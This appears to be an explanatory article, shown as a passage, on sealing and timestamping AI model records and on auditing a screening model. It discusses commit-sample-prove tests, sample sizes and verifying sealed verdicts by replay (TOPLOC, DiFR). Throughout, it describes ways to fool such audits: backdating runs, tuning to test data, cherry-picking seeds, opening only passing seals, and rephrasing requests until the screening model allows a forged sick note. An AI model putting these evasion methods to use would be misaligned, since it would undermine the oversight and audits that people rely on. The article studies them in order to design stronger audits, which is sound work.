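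| OpenTimestamps | Two or three hours | A second, then a few hours | Free | Most of Bitcoin's miners | The calendars vanish before the timestamp is complete |
| Transparency log | The operator's clock | Usually seconds | Often free | The operator and those who compare copies | The operator shows different people different lists |
| Message to a recipient | Seconds | Seconds | Free | The recipient and their mail server | The recipient loses the message or lies |

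The provider can timestamp the same digest in several ways. A token from an authority gives a precise time, and a Bitcoin timestamp limits how far a corrupt authority could have back-dated the token. Using both costs little more than using one.

### Adding an earliest date

All of these methods show only the latest date the record could have been made, so a record stamped 20 March could cover runs from February. If the provider replaced the screening model on 1 March, it might have kept favourable results from the old version and timestamped them under the new version's name.

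To set an earliest date as well, the provider needs an unpredictable public value, such as the hash of a recent Bitcoin block. In Todd's example, the block's hash begins with 17 zeros in hexadecimal, which a random hash would do about once in 2^68 tries. The miner had to search for a hash with enough zeros and couldn't know the other 47 digits until the search succeeded. Another source is a randomness beacon, a service that publishes a new random number at fixed times. In drand, one such beacon, several organisations jointly produce each number so that none of them should know it in advance.

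Adding the value to the finished record shows only that the record is recent. The provider could take a verdict from February, add a block hash from March and seal the two together. The value has to affect the run itself. Instead of choosing a seed such as 9007199254740993 for record 417, the provider could compute

seed = first 64 bits of H("seed", block hash, 417)

and do the same for the other 999 runs with their own run numbers. All times in this example are in UTC on 20 March:

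- 09:00: time in the header of the latest Bitcoin block
- 09:05: the provider computes the seeds from the block's hash and starts the runs
- 09:40: the runs finish, and the provider builds the tree and signs the statement
- 09:45:10: time in the authority's token, with an accuracy of one second
- 11:30: time in the header of the block that completes the OpenTimestamps proof

The verifier can't check the two middle times. If the first block's time could be wrong by three hours, the seeds can't be older than 06:00. The authority's token shows that the statement existed by 09:45:11, which leaves a window of about three hours and 45 minutes. A verifier who distrusts the authority and uses only Bitcoin must also allow three hours after the second block, so the window runs from 06:00 to 14:30. If the seeds came from a beacon number published at exactly 09:00, the window would be about 45 minutes.

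The window applies to the runs only if the verdicts came from those seeds. Suppose the provider attached the new seeds to verdicts from February, and the model refuses each request nine times in ten, independently for each seed. Each old verdict then has a 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, chance of matching the one the new seed would produce. The chance that all 1,000 match is about 10^-86, so a verifier who can repeat the runs exactly would almost certainly find mismatches. But if the model always refuses these requests, old verdicts would match under any seed, and the verifier would need attestation or similar evidence to date the runs.

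### Renewing a timestamp before it fails

The evidence for a digest's date can weaken over time, even though the digest itself doesn't change. Timestamping authorities' certificates expire, and a signature that is secure today may be easy to forge in twenty years. Adams and colleagues recommend timestamping a token again later to renew trust in the authority's signature.

Suppose the first authority's certificate expires after ten years. In the ninth year, the provider packages the statement, the first token, the authority's certificate and the list of certificates revoked by then, and has another authority timestamp the package's digest. In the fifteenth year, a verifier starts with the second token, which is still valid. It shows that the first token existed in the ninth year, when nobody could yet forge the first authority's signature, so the first token is genuine and its date of 20 March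 is reliable. If the provider had waited until the twelfth year and someone had learned to forge the signature in the eleventh, the second token would show only that the first existed by the twelfth year, when it could have been a forgery.

If SHA-256 is weakening, the provider has to build a second tree over the records and salts with a stronger hash function, and timestamp the new root together with the old evidence, while SHA-256 is still sound. A provider that kept only the digests can't build this tree. Timestamping only the old root again isn't enough, because the new stamp still depends on SHA-256 to connect the root to the records. Once someone can find second preimages for SHA-256, a different record could replace record 417 under the same root.

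Adams and colleagues list a patent on extending a certificate's validity, which Haber and Stornetta applied for in December 1992. How urgently a certificate needs renewing depends on the kind of attack found against its hash function. Todd titled one of his later posts "SHA1 Is Broken, But It's Still Good Enough for OpenTimestamps". The known attacks on SHA-1 find only collisions, so his title is reassuring about records from honest authors, but less so about records from a provider under suspicion.

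### Legal status in the European Union

Article 41 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2014), usually called eIDAS, requires courts to presume that a qualified timestamp shows the right date and time and that the data bound to it is intact. A party that disputes the date has to bring evidence against it. To qualify, a timestamp has to come from a trust service with qualified status, use an accurate time source linked to UTC, and bind the time to the data in a way that reasonably rules out undetected changes to the data.

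An OpenTimestamps proof doesn't get this presumption, because no qualified service signs it. Article 41 stops a court from rejecting the proof solely because it is electronic or not qualified, but the provider would still have to persuade the court that the method works. In a dispute over the screening model, the presumption would cover the date and integrity of the provider's statement, but not whether the statement is true.

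*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1929* sets standards for timestamping services, and supervisors presume that a service that meets them complies. To meet them, a service must keep its signing keys in certified hardware, scan its network for vulnerabilities every quarter, and support the RFC 3161 protocol over an encrypted web connection. The hash function must also suit how long the timestamp should last, because hash functions can become less secure with age.

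### First Proof and an e-mail from Google DeepMind

In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues tested AI systems on mathematics with *First Proof* (2026), a set of ten research questions whose answers had never appeared in public. They posted the answers in encrypted form and planned to release them on 13 February. Anyone who claimed to have solved the questions independently needed to show that their solutions came first, and the test relied on a message to a named recipient for this.

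Google DeepMind gave the FirstProof questions to Aletheia, its mathematics agent. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) report in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* that they couldn't get internal permission to publish before the deadline of 11:59 pm Pacific time. Instead, they e-mailed the solutions privately to the organisers at 11:07 pm. They published the files on 18 February, and Mohammed Abouzaid, the lead organiser, confirmed in an online discussion that the solutions had existed before the deadline.

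Abouzaid was a good choice of recipient because he and his co-authors state that none of them worked for or consulted with AI companies during the project. The method was also precise enough to establish a 52-minute margin, which a Bitcoin timestamp, uncertain by two or three hours, could not have done. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company shared its own attempts at midnight, one minute after the deadline. A minute is too short to write up ten proofs from the official answers, but that argument relies on writing speed rather than on a record of which files existed first.

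The e-mail is evidence of a date only for the solutions it contained. Feng and colleagues ran two versions of Aletheia, A and B, and later found that the file labelled as A's solution to problem 10 was actually B's. They added A's missing solution afterwards, so the only evidence for its date is DeepMind's own statement. The headline result of six solved problems does not depend on that solution, because experts also judged B's solution correct and the organisers already had it. Each version had produced solutions to six problems, so if DeepMind had stated that it was sending twelve files, the organisers would probably have noticed the gap when the e-mail arrived.

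Encrypting the answers hid them but did not necessarily commit the organisers to them. In the one-time pad, the simplest secure cipher, the sender shifts each letter of the message by the corresponding letter of a random key, with A counting as zero. The message REFUSE with the key LBXQHD becomes CFCKZH. The sender can publish CFCKZH in March, then in October reveal a different key, ARQVOJ, which decrypts it to COMPLY. Every six-letter message has a key that produces it from CFCKZH.

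Most modern ciphers use short keys, so a sender can't publish an encrypted file and later find a key that decrypts it to any message they like. But with some common ciphers, including AES-GCM, a sender can prepare one file that decrypts to different contents under two different keys. Publishing a salted digest of the answers with the file prevents this. So does publishing a commitment to the key, since one key gives only one decryption. Switching the answers would have gained the organisers of First Proof little, because mathematicians can check a proof whenever it appears. A provider that encrypts its records and promises to reveal the key later would have much more to gain from a switch.

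### The Ramanujan Challenge

The Ramanujan Challenge, which ran from 1 July to 1 August 2026, asked participants to use AI to prove formulas for mathematical constants. The organising project, Ramanujan Machine (2026), asked them not to publish complete solutions before 1 August. Its website listed each submission's SHA-256 digest with the submitter's name and a UTC time. The order of submission matters for the open conjectures because the organisers promised to use it when crediting those who proved them.

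In the table of about 160 entries, two of one participant's digests appear twice. The one beginning 3ba20131 is listed on 16 July and 24 July, and the one beginning dc6ac62f on 20 July and 24 July. Each pair almost certainly refers to the same file, so the second entry adds no evidence for the file's date, but it does show every reader that the participant submitted the same work twice. Adams and colleagues warn that timestamp tokens have this effect, since two tokens for the same data contain the same digest. A fresh salt in each submission would hide the repetition, but it would also stop readers from seeing that the contents had not changed.

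Submissions closed at 23:59 on 1 August. The organisers' own website recorded a dozen entries between 23:50 and the deadline, one of them at 23:58:59, and a final entry at 00:01:49 on 2 August. That is two minutes and 49 seconds late if the deadline was exactly 23:59:00, but if the website's clock was three minutes fast, the final entry was on time.

Anyone who saved a copy of the page could detect a later change to a digest or a time, but a saved copy can't show that the time was originally right. The organisers could have requested an RFC 3161 token for each digest as it arrived, which would have given a time from an outside clock, often accurate to a second. Participants could also have requested tokens before submitting, which would have shown that the file existed before the deadline, but not that they had sent it to the organisers by then.

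## Deciding who commits first and how many inputs to test

The provider chose the 1,000 requests in its seal of 20 March, so it could have picked requests that the screening model handled well, or adjusted the model until it handled them well. The attack by Luck and colleagues showed that a provider that knows the test data in advance can get a bad model through an audit. Claim (d) is about requests that nobody recorded. To support it, someone else has to supply the test inputs, and the provider has to commit to its model before seeing them.

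Luck and colleagues propose a remedy that follows this order, a protocol they call commit-sample-prove. The provider commits to the model, the auditor draws the test data, and the provider then gives a zero-knowledge proof of how the committed model performed on that data. The test data is independent of both the model and its training data because the auditor draws it after the commitment. An auditor who can run the model herself doesn't need the proof, but she still needs to draw the data after the provider commits. Luck and colleagues reviewed nine published auditing schemes and judged six of them at least partly vulnerable. Most of the nine papers either don't state when the provider first sees the audit data or assume that the provider's model or training data can be trusted.

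### A test in five steps

Suppose an auditor wants to know how often the screening model gives the wrong verdict on requests for medical documents. She obtains 50,000 requests from a similar service that another company runs, one from each customer, and doctors label each request ALLOW or REFUSE. The test then runs as follows:

1. On 1 April, the auditor commits to each request and, with a different salt, to its label. She builds a Merkle tree over the 50,000 pairs and publishes the root together with the rules of the test.
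2. On 7 April, the provider seals the digest of the weights, the system prompt, the temperature, the software version and the rule for computing each run's seed.
3. At noon on 8 April, the drand beacon publishes a random number. A rule from 1 April turns it into 1,000 positions in the tree, and the auditor opens the requests at those positions but not their labels.
4. By one o'clock, the provider runs the model once on each request and seals the 1,000 verdicts.
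5. On 9 April, the auditor opens the labels, and the provider opens the verdicts and the record of the model and settings. The auditor compares verdicts with labels and checks, for example by running the model again, that the sealed model produced the verdicts.

The auditor's early commitment protects the provider. If she could write the labels after seeing the verdicts, she could mark every borderline verdict as wrong. If she could replace requests after trying the model as a customer, she could fill the test with known failures. Publishing the rules on 1 April also prevents her from changing the pass mark later. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) calls for fixing the metrics, margins and analysis procedure before anyone reveals the audit data. It is easy to leave out a rule. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a study of damage done by AI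 agents, had to close five loopholes in the first version of its plan, one of which was that it didn't set the smallest denominator for calculating a miss rate.

The commitment doesn't show that the 50,000 requests are a fair sample. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how problem authors tried candidate questions on several AI models before the formal test. They dropped two problems at this stage, and the models solved none of the ten that remained. This was a sensible way to find hard problems, but the scores probably understate how well similar systems would do on unfiltered research problems.

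The provider's seal in step 2 protects the auditor and anyone who relies on her report. Without it, the provider could look at the requests first, then tune the model to them or choose whichever version did best. For the second batch of First Proof, the organisers instead accepted only systems built on models that the public could use on 28 May, the day testing began, and ran every system themselves, with no further interaction. A company could still have changed the model behind a public name during the test. A digest of the weights would have revealed the change, but outsiders rarely get one for a commercial model.

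The questions also have to stay secret until the provider has committed. For the first batch, Abouzaid and colleagues tried their questions on commercial services from Google and OpenAI. As they understood the terms, Google kept the text for three days and OpenAI kept it for 30. For the second batch, the organisers allowed such trials only on services that kept nothing.

The random draw in step 3 protects both sides, because neither can choose which requests count. The auditor could still show the provider all 50,000 requests in advance, and no commitment would reveal that. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, describe a test with no secret pool to leak. The parties fix the model, the scoring rules and a program that generates inputs from random numbers, and then a future public value, such as a lottery result, determines the inputs.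 They suggest a lottery because anyone who could rig one would have a more profitable use for that ability. If the value were public before the provider sealed the model, the provider could generate every input in advance and the test would fail.

A seed that the tester chooses gives weaker evidence, because the tester could try several and report the best result. *ATTRICITE* (2026), which describes a model for recovering citations, froze its data pipeline and then checked 100 of 6,868 records, using the seed "attricite-finalized-holdout-20260830". One record failed. If the true failure rate were 5%, about one random sample in 27 would contain at most one failure, so someone who tried a few dozen seeds could probably find a sample this good. There is no sign that this happened, and reviewing 100 records for each seed would have been tedious. But a provider with an automated test could try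 thousands of seeds in an afternoon.

Sealing the verdicts before the labels are public also protects the auditor, because a provider that saw the labels first could copy them. A replay might expose the copying, but at a temperature of 0.7 the provider could instead rerun each request until the verdict matched the label. The provider therefore has to fix the seeds in step 2. *Regulatory Considerations for Using Artificial Intelligence Models to Reduce Sample Sizes* (2026) similarly advises clinical researchers to save a model's predictions before evaluating them, so that others can repeat the evaluation.

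Neither side can change anything by step 5, so it makes little difference who opens first, except that whoever opens second can see the result and refuse to continue. The rules should therefore count an unopened verdict as wrong and an unopened label in the provider's favour. First Proof's third batch treated missing answers similarly. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), one of the five systems declined to submit answers to five of the ten problems and scored zero on each.

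### The cost of revealed inputs

After 9 April, the provider knows the 1,000 requests and their labels, so a later version of the model could do well on them without doing well on other requests. Luck and colleagues list three ways to avoid this, each with drawbacks. The auditor can keep gathering fresh data. She and the provider can use secure multiparty computation, which lets them compute a joint result without revealing their data to each other. Or the audit can continue during deployment, using customers' requests.

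The tree makes the first option easier. The auditor has opened only 1,000 of her 50,000 requests, so she has enough for 49 more tests of the same size if nobody leaks them. Test questions are much scarcer in other fields. Abouzaid and colleagues estimate that a typical mathematician produces and solves only a few suitable questions a year, and they accept that nobody can use a question for a later test once it is published. First Proof needed ten new problems for each of its three batches in 2026.

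An attacker can still tune a model to secret requests when only the score is announced. In a simulation in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (2026), an attacker repeatedly changed a model and saw only its new audit score. With 200 hidden test items and 8,000 queries, the model scored higher on the reused items than on fresh ones by more than the study's threshold in all 20 trials. The attacker failed in all 20 when the auditor drew a fresh subset each time, rounded the scores or released only one. A larger test set also helped, as the attacker succeeded in every trial with up to 800 items and in none with 3,200 or more.

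The auditor therefore also has to control who learns the results. *Evidence-Governed Adoption* recommends logging which version was tested on which items and whether its developer saw any of the results. If the developer uses a result to change the model, the auditor has to test the changed model on a new sample or use a statistical method that accounts for reusing the old one.

The same rule applies when checking the test software itself. *No Task Fails Every Time* set aside three models to try out its finished software and named a fourth in advance as a replacement. If the team fixed anything in the software after one of these models had run, that model no longer counted as unseen, and that part of the study had to start again with an unused model.

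### Opening only the successes

A seal can mislead even when its date is genuine and nobody has changed the record. Suppose a forecaster answers ten yes-or-no questions about the coming year. In January she seals all 2^10 = 1,024 possible answer sheets, and in December she opens the one that turned out to be right. The opening is valid, but she has shown no skill at forecasting.

Selective opening means sealing several predictions and revealing only the ones that come true. In *Is there a convenient way to make “sealed” predictions?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant describes a version that needs no computer, in which you mail yourself ten letters, each with a different prediction, and burn the ones that turn out wrong. Another points out that forecasters who want credit have to show that they didn't seal every possible prediction.

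The forecaster can look accurate with far fewer than 1,024 sheets. A random sheet has a 56 in 1,024 chance of getting at least eight answers right, so with 50 random sheets she has a 94% chance of holding at least one that does. She can put all 50 in one Merkle tree, publish only the root and later open a single leaf. Readers would then see one published digest instead of 50, which is another reason for the sealed statement to give the number of records.

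A provider can't seal all 2^1000 possible lists of verdicts, but it can seal several models. Suppose 20 inadequate models each have a 5% chance of passing the auditor's test, independently of one another. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If the provider then opens only the seal for a model that passed, the public doesn't learn about the other 19. The provider can get the same effect by retesting one model with fresh requests until it passes.

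Companies also select results without sealing anything. OpenAI acknowledged that for some of the February First Proof problems it presented the best of a few attempts, as judged by humans. On 1 August, Willison (2026) discussed ten mathematical results that OpenAI had obtained with an unreleased model, at a stated cost of less than $2,000 each. He noted that the company didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution. A correct proof remains correct however many attempts came before it, but readers can't work out a success rate without knowing whether OpenAI tried ten problems or 500.

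The auditor can prevent most selective opening with three rules. The provider has to post all its seals for the test in one public register, declare beforehand how many it will make, and open every one. An unopened seal counts as a failure, as an unopened verdict does. The Ramanujan Challenge's public table would meet the requirement for a register. The auditor should also announce that she will ignore seals made anywhere else, so that the provider gains nothing by keeping spares.

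A developer who posts on LessWrong as George built a register in which users can't edit or delete a sealed claim, and every claim opens automatically on a date its author chose. George ruled out deletion so that users couldn't make many similar claims and remove the inaccurate ones. To open claims without their authors' help, the service has to hold the encrypted text and have access to the keys, and George admits being able to read claims early. A provider with confidential customer requests may prefer to keep its own records and accept the penalty if it doesn't open them.

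Even a complete register shows only how many seals were made under each name. A forecaster with 50 accounts could make one seal from each, so the operator must verify users' identities. The register also can't show how many models the provider tried privately before sealing one. Private trials matter less in the auditor's test, because the provider had none of her requests before 8 April and so couldn't try models on them.

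### How many requests the auditor needs

Suppose the screening model gives the wrong verdict on a share p of all requests in the auditor's population. The chance that one random request misses the problem is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent requests all miss it is

(1 − p)^n

For p = 1%, 299 requests all miss with a probability of 0.99^299, just under 5%. The auditor therefore has a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong verdict. She can also solve the formula for n, which gives n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p), rounded up. Rarer errors require many more requests:

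| Share of wrong verdicts | Requests for a 95% chance of finding one | Requests for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

If all 1,000 verdicts in the April test match their labels, the auditor can use the same formula to bound p. Setting (1 − p)^1000 equal to 0.05 gives p = 0.299%. The bound is about 3/n, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend this rule to surgeons for n above 30 in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. They wrote when surgeons were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications, and they wanted readers to remember that a rate of zero in a small series doesn't mean the complication never happens.

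The 95% describes the test. A model with an error rate above 0.3% would have less than a 5% chance of getting through 1,000 requests without a mistake. The probability that this model's error rate is below 0.3% also depends on how likely the auditor thought a bad model was before the test, so it may not be 95%.

One wrong verdict in 1,000 raises the bound to about 0.5%, and three raise it to about 0.8%. The auditor has to set the number of requests and the permitted number of errors in advance. Otherwise she could stop after a long run without errors, or keep testing until an early error was only a small share of the results.

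To allow for selective opening, she can make the test harder. If the provider declares 20 models, she can require that each inadequate one has at most a 0.25% chance of passing, which keeps the chance that any of them passes below 5%. For a 1% error rate, each model must then answer 597 requests without a mistake, about twice as many as when testing a single model.

Many useful models make too many mistakes to pass a test that allows none, so an auditor needs a margin to certify their error rates. In Luck and colleagues' example, she accepts a model if its measured error rate is at most t + δ, where t is the rate she wants and δ is the margin. A model with a true rate of t or less almost always passes, while one with a true rate above t + 2δ almost always fails. The chance of either mistake is at most 2e^(−2nδ²), where n is the number of requests tested. With 10,000 requests and a margin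 of two percentage points, it is below 0.1%. If t is 5%, a pass means the true error rate is at most 9%. Halving the margin lowers that limit to 7% but takes 40,000 requests, nearly the auditor's whole supply.

In Couteau and colleagues' method, the provider scores all the outputs and sends the scores to the auditor, who checks some at random. If 2% of the scores are false, 149 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one false score, however many scores the provider sent. The auditor must choose which scores to check after the provider has fixed them all, or the provider could score those few honestly and invent the rest. The method reduces her work in running the model and judging its outputs, but if the inputs come from real people, she still has to collect the full sample. Couteau and colleagues prove that in general no exchange with the provider can avoid this.

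Their method also allows for honest disagreement over labels if it is small enough. If the auditor's doctors and the provider's doctors disagree on 3% of requests, the test can separate acceptable from unacceptable models only when their error rates differ by more than six percentage points.

### Requests that the bound does not cover

O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a business statistics textbook, states that the rule of three requires independent trials with only two possible outcomes and a constant probability. To meet these conditions, the auditor must draw the requests at random from the population, the doctors must label them correctly, and the provider must not change the model partway through. The provider must also not have known the requests when it sealed the model.

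Test cases can fail to be independent even when no one cheats. *Evidence-Governed Adoption* gives the example of several test cases that come from one user session. If the auditor had taken 20 requests from each of 50 customers, and the model always treated one customer's requests alike, she would have had only 50 independent results, and the upper bound on the error rate would have been about 6% instead of 0.3%. She avoided this by taking one request per customer.

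Randomness in the model's output is a smaller problem. At a temperature of 0.7, the same request may get a wrong verdict in one run and a correct one in the next, so p is the probability that a randomly chosen request gets a wrong verdict in a single run. A model that always fails on the same 1% of requests and a model that fails 1% of the time on every request both have p = 1%. The auditor can tell them apart only by repeating requests with different seeds.

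The bound applies to the population she sampled, and her requests came from another company's customers. Couteau and colleagues show that if every group of inputs has a share of the real population within τ of its share of the test population, the real error rate can exceed the bound by up to τ. With τ = 2%, a bound of 0.3% becomes 2.3%. The effect can be much larger for small groups. If a tenth of the test requests concern children, the error rate among real requests about children could differ from the tested rate by up to 50 percentage points. Their method doesn't measure τ, and estimating it may itself take a large sample.

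A random test of practical size will almost certainly miss a fault that affects very few inputs. Suppose the screening model wrongly allows every request from one particular customer number. There are 10^9 possible numbers, so if they are all equally likely, 1,000 random requests have about one chance in a million of including that number. For a 95% chance, the auditor would need about three billion requests. She could therefore honestly pass a model that lets that customer get a forged sick note every day.

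People who choose their requests deliberately cause a bigger problem, because they aren't drawing at random from the auditor's population. A customer who wants a forged note will rephrase the request until the model allows it. If each new wording had a 0.3% chance of success, 1,000 independent attempts would give the customer a 95% chance of finding one that works, by the auditor's formula. Someone who learns from each refusal will probably need fewer. Couteau and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for tests in which a program slightly alters each input, because the result holds for the average alteration but not for every permitted one.

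The auditor has to search for these failures as a determined customer would. One request that triggers a failure is enough to prove that the model can fail. If she finds none, she can report how hard she looked, but she can't estimate an error rate from the search, because she didn't choose the requests at random.

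## Checking a sealed record by running the model again

Suppose a verifier receives the weights of the screening model in October, along with 1,000 records that the provider says it sealed on 20 March. The verifier can check whether these are the records sealed in March and whether the model gives the verdicts written in them.

The verifier first recomputes the root from the records and salts and compares it with the one in the timestamped statement. This check is exact, so any correct program on any computer gets the same answer.

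For the second check, the verifier should run the model again on the recorded inputs, with the recorded settings and seeds, and compare the old and new verdicts one at a time. Comparing a digest of the 1,000 new verdicts with a digest of the old ones usually fails even when everyone is honest. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 98% of word pieces matched when two parties ran the same model with the same seed. If exactly 98% of the verdicts matched, independently of one another, about 20 would differ, and the chance of getting the same digest would be about two in a billion. A digest also can't show whether 20 verdicts changed or all of them did, so the verifier should use hashes only to check the recorded bytes.

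### Why the same model gives different answers

At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the word piece with the highest score, so it doesn't use random numbers. Its answers can still vary because of rounding.

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits, and the score for REFUSE is the sum of 10.0 and four terms of 0.04. If the computer starts with 10.0 and adds the small terms one at a time, each addition gives 10.04, which rounds to 10.0, so the total is 10.0. If it adds the small terms first, they sum to 0.16, and the total of 10.16 rounds to 10.2. If the score for ALLOW is 10.1, the model answers ALLOW with the first order and REFUSE with the second.

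Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, attributes the changing order of addition to batch size. Servers process several customers' requests together in a batch, and the small programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, split up a sum differently depending on the size of the batch. When the batch is large, each core of the graphics card can add up a whole row by itself, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the kernel divides each row among several cores and combines their subtotals. The paper argues that a common explanation, that the cores finish in an unpredictable sequence, is mostly wrong for running language models. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics card gave exactly the same result every time.

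The effect can be large in absolute terms. In one test, Thinking Machines Lab multiplied a row of 4,096 numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. The results, which were sums of terms as large as a million, differed by up to 1,669. The same request may therefore get a different answer when the server is less busy, and a customer can't see or control how busy it is.

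*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or type of graphics cards, or the batch size, can significantly change a model's responses. The problem is worst in models that write out their reasoning before they answer, because a rounding difference near the start can change the rest of the text.

Thinking Machines Lab gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. The model produced 80 different answers, each 1,000 word pieces long, and the most common one appeared 78 times. Two of the 1,000 answers picked at random would match less than 8% of the time, so a verifier who compared their digests would suspect tampering more than nine times out of ten. All the answers matched for the first 102 word pieces. At the 103rd, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York"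 as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City".

The screening model's one-word verdicts are much less prone to this. A rounding difference changes a verdict only if ALLOW and REFUSE were almost tied. If the provider later switches to a model that writes a page of reasoning before each verdict, replays will become less reliable.

### Making a replay exact

A provider can remove the effect of batch size by using kernels that always add numbers in the same order. Thinking Machines Lab had to change three operations: matrix multiplication, attention (which combines information from earlier parts of the text) and a step that rescales the numbers between layers. The usual attention kernel might split 1,000 stored entries into four groups of 250 when the server is quiet and into fewer groups when it is busy. The new kernel always uses groups of 256, so the last group holds the remaining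 232. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

The kernels made the model slower. With vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, a smaller Qwen model took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests in the normal mode. It took 55 seconds with the first version of the new kernels and 42 seconds after Thinking Machines Lab improved the one for attention. These kernels were not heavily optimised, so the remaining slowdown of about 60% could probably be reduced. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, another serving program, that builds on this work.

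Even when the order of addition is fixed, a different graphics card or software version can give different numbers, so a verifier who wants an exact replay needs the same kind of card and the same software as the provider used in March. Karvonen and colleagues expect that verifiers will still need statistical methods, because companies serve models on several kinds of hardware and often write their own kernels.

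The provider could use the deterministic mode for the 1,000 sealed runs and the faster mode for its customers. The verifier could then replay the sealed runs exactly, but would be testing a slightly different system from the one customers use. In most cases the difference is probably too small to matter, but the provider should still record which mode it used.

### Scoring the recorded answer

If the verifier generates a new answer and it differs at the third word, everything after that point may differ as well, even if the model hasn't changed. The verifier can avoid this by giving the model the recorded answer along with the input and checking what the model computes at each position. An early disagreement then doesn't affect later positions, because the model always continues from the recorded text. Checking an answer this way is also faster than generating it, since the model can process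 all the positions at once. Karvonen and colleagues put the speedup at three to five times in practice. There is no speedup for one-word verdicts, which have only one position to check.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to compare activations, the numbers a model computes internally on the way to an answer. For every 32 new word pieces, the provider stores a short fingerprint made from the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the model's last hidden layer. Rounding affects large activations less than small ones. In a test with 2,000 prompts on a Llama model, 99.5% of the 128 largest activations had the same binary exponent (roughly, the same order of magnitude) in both runs, compared with 91.5% of all 4,096.

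Storing a point's position and value takes six bytes. To save space, the software finds a polynomial that passes through all 128 points and stores its coefficients, which take two bytes each. It works with whole numbers modulo a chosen value, so the encoding adds no rounding errors. The fingerprint takes 258 bytes, whereas the full activations for 32 word pieces would take 262 kilobytes.

The verifier recomputes the activations, finds the 128 largest, and evaluates the polynomial at their positions. If a position was not among the provider's 128, the polynomial gives a meaningless value, so the test must tolerate some mismatches. For bf16, a common 16-bit number format, the test rejects a fingerprint if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the remaining digits differ too much on average. Ong and colleagues report that, in tests on three models, the method caught every change of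 model, prompt or numerical precision they tried, and raised no false alarms across different graphics cards and attention kernels.

Karvonen and colleagues dispute how far this result extends. They found that a single threshold for all models fails to detect small changes such as quantization, storing a model's numbers with fewer bits so that it needs fewer computing resources to run. The two findings may be compatible, since a threshold loose enough to accept unaltered models on every machine can also accept a slightly compressed one.

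Their second objection matters more in the dispute over the sick note. A fingerprint shows that someone ran the model on this text, but not that the model generated it. A provider could write REFUSE itself, run the model on the input followed by that word, and store a valid fingerprint. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes a language model trained on many independent contributors' computers, therefore lists separate checks on the computation and on the sampling. The verifiers check TOPLOC fingerprints up to 100 times faster than the contributors generate the answers. They can also check just a random selection, because contributors don't know which answers will be tested and so risk a penalty on any of them.

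### Checking the choice of words

Karvonen and colleagues' main method, Token-DiFR, tests whether the model would have chosen the recorded words. It relies on how most serving software picks a word piece at random. The software uses the seed to generate one random number for each candidate, multiplies it by the temperature, adds it to the candidate's score and picks the highest total:

total = score + temperature × random number

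A verifier with the weights and the seed can repeat this calculation. If the recorded word piece has the highest total, its divergence is zero. Otherwise, its divergence is the gap between its total and the highest one, up to a fixed maximum.

For record 417, suppose the verifier computes a score of 4.00 for REFUSE and 2.50 for ALLOW. At a temperature of 0.7, these scores lead to a refusal about 90% of the time. If the seed gives random numbers of −0.50 and 1.60, the totals are 3.65 for REFUSE and 3.62 for ALLOW, so a record that says ALLOW has a divergence of only 0.03. Rounding could explain this, because scores of 3.98 and 2.52 on the provider's machine would put ALLOW ahead by 0.01. But if both random numbers were 0.20, the totals would be 4.14 and 2.64, and the same record would have a divergence of 1.50. Rounding is very unlikely to explain a gap that large, so the verifier would suspect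 another model, other settings or an invented verdict.

One divergence is rarely conclusive, so the verifier averages many and compares the average with those from honest runs on trusted hardware. With 300 word pieces, the method separated a model compressed to four bits from the original with an AUC above 0.999, meaning that the compressed model's batch had the higher score in more than 99.9% of random pairs. For a Llama model with eight billion parameters, a few thousand word pieces were enough to detect a wrong seed, a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, or compression of the model's short-term memory to eight bits. The temperature change was harder to detect in a larger Qwen model when honest runs could come from two types of graphics card, because the honest scores then varied more.

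The 1,000 sealed verdicts, each one word piece long, probably give less evidence of which model ran than 1,000 word pieces of ordinary prose would. If the model is almost certain about most requests, a compressed version will give the same verdicts on those, so only the close calls can show that it was used.

The seeds have to come from a rule the provider doesn't control, like the one based on a block hash, because Token-DiFR can't detect a provider that picked a convenient seed. The provider could also use the tolerance for rounding to pick the verdict it preferred in close calls. With a 2% mismatch rate, this might affect roughly 20 of the 1,000 records. Honest mismatches should go in both directions about equally often, so the chance of all 20 favouring REFUSE by accident would be about one in a million.

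Karvonen and colleagues also offer Activation-DiFR, a fingerprint that needs very little text. Each party multiplies its activations by the same random matrix to get a short list of numbers, and the verifier measures the distance between the two lists. Two word pieces are enough to detect four-bit compression, and the fingerprints are 25 to 75% smaller than those of earlier methods with similar accuracy. Like TOPLOC, Activation-DiFR can't show that the model generated the text.

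### When the provider keeps the weights

TOPLOC and both DiFR methods require the verifier to run the model, which a company with a secret model won't usually allow. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, propose random audits instead:

1. The provider publishes a hash of the full-precision model.
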